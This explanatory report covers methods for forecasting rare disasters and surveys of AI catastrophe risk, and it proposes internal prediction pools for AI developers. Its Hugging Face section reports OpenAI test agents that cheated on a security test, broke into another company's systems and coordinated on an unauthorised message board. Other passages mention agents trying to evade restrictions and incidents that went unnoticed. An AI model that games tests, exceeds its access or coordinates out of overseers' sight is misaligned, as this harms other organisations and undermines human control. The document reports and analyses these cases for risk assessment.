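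None of the ten questions was about a rare event. Lehmann's review covers a study in which Atanasov and others compared scoring methods on low-probability events. People whose rewards depended on a combination of other people's forecasts did better than people with no reward for accuracy, and about as well as people rewarded by Brier score.

The second trial by Karger and colleagues shows that two teams can agree and both be wrong. In August 2020 they asked two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters to predict US deaths from COVID-19, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the total for 2020. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the reported total was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly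 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. If forecasters were scored on how closely they agreed with each other, one who shared the others' mistake would have scored well.

Reciprocal scoring can also penalize a forecaster for using evidence the other team lacks. If the engineer puts the chance of an outage at 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1%, she can expect a better score by answering 1%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. In their example, each person on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a given piece of evidence, so the chance that all 50 of them miss it is 0.5%. In a team of ten it is 35%, and if the engineer is the only person in the company who has seen the failed test, it is 100%. Anyone on the other team who finds the evidence still has to persuade enough colleagues to move the median.

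According to *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the method is appealing because the most accurate answer becomes the natural meeting point if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy. For a rare disaster, though, a round number such as 1% is also a natural meeting point, and it takes no work to find.

Reciprocal scoring may be more useful for judgements other than the probability itself. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using such methods to judge which questions are most informative and which safety measures would help most. The COVID-19 trial gives this idea some support. The teams greatly underestimated deaths, but several of their policy rankings agreed with later studies. An exception was the three-week stay-at-home order, which they rated the best single measure, though several studies found weak evidence for such orders.

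### Markets that settle themselves

A market can also settle against its own last forecast. In the design from *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), each member forecasts once, in turn, after seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, a program ends the market with a small fixed probability. When the market ends, the program pays the last few members a flat fee and scores everyone else against the final forecast.

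Self-resolving markets adapt the payments from Hanson's market maker. If b is 100 and the engineer raises the probability of an outage from 1% to 5%, in an ordinary market she gains 161 points if the outage happens and loses 4.1 if it doesn't. A self-resolving market pays the average of these two results, weighted by the final forecast. If the final forecast is 4%, she gets 0.04 × 161 − 0.96 × 4.1, or about 2.5 points. If it is 1%, she loses about 2.5. She no longer has to wait for an outage to be rewarded, or lose 99 bets for each one she wins.

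Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is each member's best strategy if everyone else is honest and enough people forecast after her. Without those later forecasts, she could gain by misleading the person whose answer determines her reward. The proof also assumes that members' evidence is independent given the true answer.

The number of later forecasters matters a great deal for small probabilities. If each member has seen a test that is right 80% of the time, then by the researchers' bound it takes 21 later forecasters to guarantee that the final forecast a member expects is within one percentage point of her own belief. It takes 31 to guarantee a tenth of a point, the precision needed to tell 1% from 0.1%. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer might be enough in practice, but a pool of a dozen engineers is probably too small.

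Members gain nothing by repeating the same number, because the market awards points only for changing the forecast. The greater danger is that everyone has read the same mistaken safety report. An engineer who disagrees with it loses points when the final forecaster goes back to 1%. The final forecaster could also be someone who wants the forecast to stay low. If 3 of 30 members want this and the order is random, there is a 10% chance that one of them goes last.

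Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams's *Self-resolving information markets* (2018) and a later comparison by Ahlstrom-Vij alone, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, tested simpler versions, in which contracts pay out at the market's closing price. The idea is that traders will take a question at face value and bet as if the real outcome would settle it. The later study found these self-resolving markets and ordinary markets practically equal in accuracy.

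Lehmann doubts that this result means much. The traders bet play money on the share of black balls in an urn, in a session of about ten minutes, and very few passed a test of whether they understood the rules. They may not have noticed how their market differed from an ordinary one. In another experiment, with 78 people, three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and all of them did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Srinivasan and colleagues say that their own design still needs testing.

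Members of a company pool would also play repeatedly, which can teach them to cheat. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, people played many rounds of a game that paid them for matching another player's report. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and they were less truthful than people paid a flat fee.

A pool could instead settle bets using a forecast made much later. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet when the event is closer and they know more. For example, a five-year question could pay out each year at the following year's price. If evidence of a danger builds up gradually, this would reward members for noticing it before their colleagues do, but it would not help with a disaster that comes without warning.

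Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose paying members for evidence as well as forecasts. Members could do either one alone, for example by submitting a test result without betting. If no outside event can settle the question, the market settles after collecting a set number of pieces of evidence, and each answer's chance of winning depends on how much of the evidence supports it. Hossain and colleagues prove that members gain almost nothing by holding evidence back, but they have not tested the design with real traders, and it relies on a language model to check submissions.

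A company asking about outages would care most about the payment for evidence, because a failed backup test is more useful to its managers than a price that has moved from 1% to 5%. Settling the pool on the number of supporting items would work less well here, because one report of a serious fault might be stronger evidence of a coming catastrophe than a hundred reports of minor ones.

### Tickets to a refuge

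In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposes solving the problem of the missing payment by trading something people would want in a catastrophe. He imagines a shelter in a mine, with food and power for years, where forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs live in rotation. Organisers would auction tickets for the amateur places years ahead, and people could then trade them. Some tickets would be valid only if a stated event had just happened, such as a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia.

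Hanson would pair each refuge with an ordinary holiday resort. Suppose a resort stay is worth $1,000, and a ticket valid only after a diplomatic break costs $20. This implies a 2% chance of a break. Suppose a refuge place is worth $1 million in a disaster and nothing otherwise, and a ticket for it, also valid only after a break, costs $2,000. This implies a 0.2% chance of a break followed by a disaster, so a disaster would follow about one break in ten.

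The second figure depends on valuing a place at $1 million. If people would value it at $10 million, the same price implies a chance of 0.02%. *Compare Refuge, Resort* lists other influences on the price, including interest rates, general wealth, the number of refuge places, and the risks that a ticket holder arrives too late or that the administrators turn her away. Trading refuge tickets for resort tickets would roughly correct for interest rates and wealth, because these affect both prices, but not for the risk of being turned away. One reader of Hanson's proposal expected those in power to confiscate the tickets. *Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that tickets are useful only in disasters where shelters help and people have time to reach them.

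A rise in ticket prices could still be a warning, even if nobody could read an exact probability from them. But tickets work because people want the place itself, so they can't be play money, and a company's pool can't easily copy the idea.

### Betting on deaths

Many people think it is wrong to bet on deaths, and this objection helped end the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market before it opened. Part of the objection is practical, since someone who stands to gain from an attack or an accident has a reason to cause it. Play money largely removes that incentive. In the earlier example based on Google's prizes, a point was worth 2.5 to 10 cents, so 92 points from an outage would be worth at most about $9.

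The other part concerns respect for the victims, and using points instead of money doesn't remove it. A bank employee who climbs a leaderboard because a fire killed her colleagues hasn't made any money, but their families could reasonably be appalled that the company ran the contest. Insurers and safety engineers estimate the chance of deaths every day without causing much offence, which suggests that people object more to someone winning than to the estimate itself.

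For questions about deaths, an organisation could therefore use a poll with private scores and no prizes. It would lose some of the benefit of a pool, because rewards for accuracy seem to help. In the online trial of reciprocal scoring, people without such rewards spent the least time on their forecasts and made the largest errors.

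## What do existing forecasts say about AI disasters, and how good has forecasting on AI been?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a large poll on catastrophes, with many questions about AI. Its organisers also ran the survey in which the public gave very different answers in odds and in percentages. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

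The participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. For questions running past 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

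| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability estimate is about six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe by 2100 and 200 times for extinction by 2030. However, the superforecasters' extinction estimate of one in a million may depend heavily on how the institute worded the question.

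Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction from AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that the experts who signed up were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which would raise their estimates.

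### Why four months of discussion changed so little

The organisers hoped that participants would move towards each other's views after hearing the other side's best arguments, but few did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants were partly looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. Their evidence is that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

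An innocent explanation is easier to find for the first of these observations than for the second. Someone who thinks the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

Some participants blamed the format. They described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous members, hastily written notes, and replies that took more than a week. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. A participant who had often changed his mind in conversation doubted that he had ever done so in a comment thread.

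A smaller study by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the format was only part of the problem. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The institute looked for questions whose answers would change people's minds and found mostly different ones for each group, so evidence that changed one group's view would often not change the other's. The worried group would learn most from progress in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

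The groups disagreed less about longer periods, so part of their dispute was about when a disaster might happen. Near-term economic effects and many AI capabilities, which often come up in public arguments about AI risk, did not seem to affect either group's forecast much.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, are one possible way to choose between the groups. The people with the best scores gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts who scored in the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, against 12% for all the AI experts. Hadshar warns against relying on this, because superforecasters scored higher mainly by being better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

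### Progress that forecasters thought unlikely

By 2025, the institute could settle 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned how well AI systems would do on tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, exam questions from many subjects; QuALITY, reading comprehension on long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to what happened:

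| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every test. The four questions weren't independent, because all of them depended on how quickly language models improved. If they amount to a single question, the results favour the experts by odds of only about 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they had been independent.

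The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by about twice as much as the superforecasters. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, which proved right for AI and wrong for climate technology. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

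We can learn little from these results about who is right on catastrophe. Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The most and least worried forecasters also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the way those questions resolved couldn't show which group was more accurate.

However, underestimating AI progress makes a low estimate of AI risk less believable. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI systems that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters became certain that AGI was coming by then, their median estimate would therefore more than quadruple, but it would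 still be only half the experts' original one.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its second round, from August to September 2025, surveyed 277 computer scientists, economists, people working in industry and staff of policy think tanks (*Wave 2*, 2025).

The panel expected slower progress than occurred on a measure kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened in April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had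 closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

Superforecasters have changed their minds the most. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040, on a 1-to-10 scale, about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect some milestones sooner than the panel's experts do. For example, the median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

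### AI and engineered epidemics

Forecasters who misjudge the speed of AI progress can also misjudge the probability of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey that asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the yearly probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

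Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the specialists' answers meant that their risk estimate should rise fivefold. They could instead have decided that the test measured less than they had thought. The survey can't show which reaction would be right, and waiting won't show it soon, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely either way. The chance is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%.

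The study is more useful for comparing safeguards. The specialists put the risk at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. They lowered this to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented people from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Even a reader who distrusts these figures could conclude that the specialists think these two measures would remove most of the added risk.

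### Are forecasts about AI barely better than chance?

In Collier's interview, Dan Schwarz says that the best accuracy people achieve on questions about the future of AI is "not that much better than random chance", whereas on macroeconomics they are "closer to perfect oracles".

Schwarz gives no figures for this, and it reflects the difficulty of the questions as much as the skill of the forecasters. He thinks a good question is one on which capable forecasters disagree and keep changing their minds as they research. If organisers pick AI questions that way, many will have probabilities near 50%, and even an excellent forecaster will score only slightly better than someone who always answers 50%. The same people would score much better on an easier set of AI questions.

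Forecasters can easily beat chance on a rare disaster. Someone who says 1% will outscore someone who says 50% nearly every time, without knowing whether the true chance is 1% or 0.01%. So Schwarz's remark doesn't show that low forecasts of AI disasters are wrong, though beating chance wouldn't show that they are right either. The record on AI progress gives more reason to doubt these forecasts, because its errors are mostly in one direction. In the tournament, the panel and the biology study, people expected AI to take longer to do things than it did.

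### What the expert panel says about disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much this matters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

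| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the date most relevant to an organisation making plans now, the increase is more than twelvefold.

The panel's estimate of 10% by 2100, which assumes rapid AI progress, is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular speed. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the figure is most likely lower because the institute asked different people. The tournament had 30 AI experts answering, and the panel is much larger and more varied. Expert estimates of AI risk depend partly on which experts are asked.

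The panel also forecast a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave this a median probability of 62%, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 16% to 18% by that date, a forecast that can be checked fairly soon. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems next.

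Another recent survey produced far higher figures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Westerman and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if companies stay on their current course, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

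Most of the difference from the panel's 0.08% to 1% by 2030 comes from the definition. Saeri and colleagues count more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. But the panel gave about a 16% chance by 2031 even to its smaller harm event, which has the same financial threshold and needs only 50 deaths. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 85%. The risks overlap a lot, so the implied chance is lower, and the intangible harms may explain some of the remaining gap. The two groups' estimates are still hard to reconcile. Rating 24 risks one after another may also lead people to give each a substantial probability, as people do when a question lists many possible answers.

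Settlement can go wrong even when forecasters anticipate the kind of event that occurs, because the question's wording may exclude it. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

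### Public questions on AI catastrophe

Anyone can look up a current probability of AI catastrophe on Metaculus or Manifold. Some of the questions have hundreds of forecasters:

| Question | Site | Probability | People | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by 10% within five years, from any cause, by 2100 | Metaculus | 35% | 398 | August 2025 |
| If a global catastrophe occurs, AI is the cause | Metaculus | 25% | 468 | June 2026 |
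| If an AI catastrophe occurs, it kills 95% or more | Metaculus | 30% | 329 | June 2026 |
| AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | Metaculus | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |

The first question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), and the two conditional ones belong to the same series on Metaculus. Multiplying the first two rows gives about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, close to the panel's figure for rapid progress. Multiplying that by the third row gives about a 2.6% chance of one that kills nearly everybody, which is consistent with the 2% for *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024).

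The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The middle half of the answers to the first question ranges from 10% to 60%, which would put the 9% anywhere between 2.5% and 15%. The forecast probability that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people rose from 22% in August 2025 to 30% in June 2026, although forecasters can't have learned anything from a question resolving in that time.

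Manifold's extinction price, listed in Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, is seven times the Metaculus figure, even though Manifold's market has the most participants. As with other distant questions, traders have little reason to correct the price, since a seller would tie up 86 points for over 70 years to gain 14.

Prices on smaller markets are even stranger. In Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, which had eight traders, the answer "never" stood at 22%, implying a 78% chance of such a disaster by 2100. *AI Doom Markets*, a list of similar questions, notes that many of them are not liquid. It also includes a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would settle the relevant markets correctly.

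### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody died, so it was a small disaster compared with the events above, but it is the kind of precursor event a pool should be able to help with. It is also a rare chance to see what forecasters had said beforehand.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and used at least three previously unknown security flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. One Hugging Face employee noticed that the agents sent destructive commands to the cloud service only in a mode that simulates the result.

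No public pool seems to have had a question in advance on whether an AI company's agents would break into another company. The closest was Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, which runs to the end of 2045. In February 2026 it stood at 60%, with five traders. If the risk is constant over the period, that implies about a 2% chance by July. But the traders had probably not thought about the next five months, so the 2% is weak evidence of what they expected by July.

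It isn't clear that the break-in should resolve that question as yes, either. The question is about a deployed AI system, but these agents were running in a test, one of them on a model that OpenAI had not released. Traders could also dispute whether Hugging Face counts as a restricted, high-risk system.

Other markets had covered related events. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* gave an 82% chance in January 2025 that an AI system would copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030, with 17 traders. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* concerned the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It stood at 41% in May 2026 with 36 traders. One trader, apparently a program, had estimated 18% and bet 78 points on "no", which moved the price only from 43% to 40%. Neither market would have given Hugging Face reason to expect an attack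 from another company's test.

After the incident, 14 people forecasting on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* (2026) put the chance that the agents had taken any of OpenAI's own model weights at 7%. This fits Schwarz's view that public markets mostly track risks that somebody else has already identified. He learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020, early enough to change his plans, but he now thinks the big markets become interesting only after a subject has attracted a lot of trading.

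Epoch AI argues that the agents' ability to do this was no surprise, because expert assessments and tests of hacking skill already pointed that way. That is a reasonable defence of forecasting from test results, although Epoch published it the day after OpenAI's announcement, when it was easy to see which evidence had mattered. The argument also doesn't address whether the agents would try to break in. METR's investigation in August 2026 found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Public tests of hacking skill don't measure whether agents will behave this way, and the people best placed to suspect that they might were OpenAI employees.

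### What the developers say

The companies building AI publish their own judgements of its risks, usually in words rather than numbers. Anthropic claimed in its risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Readers have to guess the probability, as they do with intelligence analysts' written reports, because "low" could mean 1% or 0.01%.

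METR reviewed the claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of their training or the company's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the estimate will become outdated as they improve, and forecasters have repeatedly misjudged how fast that happens.

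Individual employees can be far more worried than the official wording suggests. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He judged current models to be low-risk, so his concern is about their successors. His figure is at least nine times the estimate the tournament's AI experts gave for extinction by 2050, and over 300 times the superforecasters' estimate. The newsletter also covers the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could cause extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. People who resign or speak publicly are unlikely to be typical, so their statements don't show the spread of opinion inside a company. A closed pool could measure that spread, but no developer has published one.

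### People who disagree on the level may agree on the ranking

Despite the gap between these estimates, some of the people who disagree most about how likely an AI disaster is would make similar choices about how to use extra resources. The tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among catastrophic risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded compared with other risks. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters in the final survey put nuclear war first and AI second.

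The ranking of risks also depends on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction, so an organisation that asked about only one would get different priorities from an organisation that asked about the other. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was much more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

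The superforecasters and the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over roughly the next century, both rank AI as the greatest risk. Hadshar says they also agree on the ratios between risks, but Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is five times theirs. They also rank the other risks differently. Ord thinks engineered diseases are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at about seven times the risk from engineered diseases.

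Some of the disagreement about how high the risk is may reflect temperament. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for diseases and nuclear war.

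## How could an organisation use an internal pool to estimate AI disasters?

Outside estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of ten or more, and an AI company's staff know things about its systems that outsiders don't, so a closed pool is an obvious thing to try. However, no AI developer, government safety institute or regulator seems to have published an account of an internal pool on AI disasters.

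### What AI organisations do now

Google and Anthropic have built internal markets where staff bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project, according to the newsletter The Deep View, citing the news site The Information. Neither company appears to have published prices on AI risk.

OpenAI says it forecasts risks, but it has not said that it uses a pool. In a statement to the US Senate, Madry, who led the company's Preparedness team, listed "forecasting of risks" among the team's tasks. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It draws on model tests, literature reviews, market analyses and talks with experts, and sorts models into tiers by what they can do. A tier shows that a model could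 help with an attack, but not how likely the attack is.

Anthropic came closer to a pool when it surveyed 16 employees for its February 2026 risk report. The company argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model did so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer much use, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people at first chose an answer other than the lowest. After Anthropic contacted them, four agreed with the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered directly.

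That lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that fifteen people who choose it could all believe 0% or all believe 49%. METR also thought that contacting only the people whose answers implied a higher risk could push answers down, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. The wording may have had the same effect, since one heading asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" soon. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a key field.

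METR suggested adding an answer for chances below 1%, or letting people give any percentage. The second option is better for estimating the chance of a disaster, because a "below 1%" box would group answers of 0.9% with answers of 0.001%.

Words are also a poor way to track changes in risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can't tell whether the company's estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. If 50 employees had given probabilities before and after the incidents, the company would at least know how much their estimates had changed.

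Regulators allow for pools but do not run them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. They may express these estimates in words, as a score or as a range of percentages. When companies estimate how soon their models will reach a more dangerous tier, they may use surveys and combined forecasts produced with other developers. These joint forecasts would be a natural way to start the shared record that no single organisation can build quickly. At the July 2026 meeting of the code's signatories, the main safety topics were monitoring how people use models and what to do when a competitor releases something unsafe, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

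The experts who led the drafting of the code also recommended that the EU's AI Office set up a foresight unit. They had found that nobody there was responsible for following the latest AI developments and working out what they meant for the office.

### Splitting a disaster into steps

If a pool gives an AI catastrophe a 0.03% chance this year, the developer will never collect enough results to check the figure. But members may find it easier to judge the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a developer asks its pool three questions and gets these answers:

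| Question | Pool's answer |
|---|---|
| Will one of our AI agents break into another organisation's computers this year? | 30% |
| If so, will the break-in cause serious harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses? | 5% |
| If it causes serious harm, will that grow into a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity? | 2% |

The chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If the chance of serious harm were 15% instead of 5%, and the chance of it growing into a catastrophe were 6% instead of 2%, the result would be 27 in 10,000. The developer can check only the 30% estimate within a year, and one year's result is weak evidence of whether that estimate is accurate.

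The other two answers would take far longer to test. To rule out a 15% chance that a break-in causes serious harm, the developer would need 19 break-ins in a row that caused none. At roughly one break-in every three years, that would take about 60 years. To rule out a 6% chance that serious harm becomes a catastrophe, the developer would need 49 cases of serious harm in a row without a catastrophe, and it would surely close before it had that many.

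Splitting the estimate into steps is still useful because it shows what people disagree about. One engineer might put the chance of a break-in at 3% and the chance that it causes serious harm at 50%. With the table's 2% for the last step, she reaches the same total of 3 in 10,000. But she would spend the safety budget on limiting the damage from a break-in, while a colleague who agreed with the table would probably spend more on preventing one.

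The developer can also add questions about earlier steps towards a disaster, which happen more often. For example, an agent might try to get round a restriction dozens of times a quarter during testing. The pool could forecast how many attempts will get past the first safeguard, and the developer would know the answer within months.

A pool can settle these questions correctly only if the company notices the events. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that the earliest of a series of incidents there happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began reviewing records of its tests. A pool forecasting whether such an incident would happen by the end of June would have settled the question as no and rewarded the people who were wrong. Organisers should wait several months after the deadline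 before settling, and have someone search for incidents instead of waiting for reports.

Members also have to answer each question as if the earlier steps had really happened. Suppose the developer's safety work is equally likely to be good or bad. A break-in leads to serious harm 1% of the time if the work is good and 9% if it is bad, an average of 5%. Serious harm becomes a catastrophe 0.4% of the time if the work is good and 3.6% if it is bad, an average of 2%. But if serious harm has already happened, there is a 90% chance that the safety work is bad. The right answer to the last question is then about 3.3% instead of 2%, which raises the estimated chance of a catastrophe from 3 to 4.9 in 10,000.

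The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that start without a break-in, such as a person using a model to make a weapon. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% in a year without a break-in, including them adds 7 in 10,000 to the estimate, which is more than twice the original total.

Splitting an estimate into more steps doesn't necessarily improve it. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, and got about 5%. If each of his first five figures were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 12%. Critics of this method say that people seldom give probabilities close to 100%, so each added step lowers the result. If ten steps are all certain to happen and members say 90% for each, the result is 35%.

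Staff have no special knowledge of how well society would cope with a serious AI accident, so the developer could use an outside panel for the last step. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 in effect gave a 16% chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2031. They gave a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. If every catastrophe starts as a smaller disaster, about 0.5% of smaller disasters would become catastrophes with slow progress, and about 6% with rapid progress. These figures are rough because the panel estimated the chance of a smaller disaster without assuming a speed of progress. Some panel members also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before deaths reached 10% of humanity, which is a reason to choose a figure at the lower end.

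### Reading a rise as an alarm

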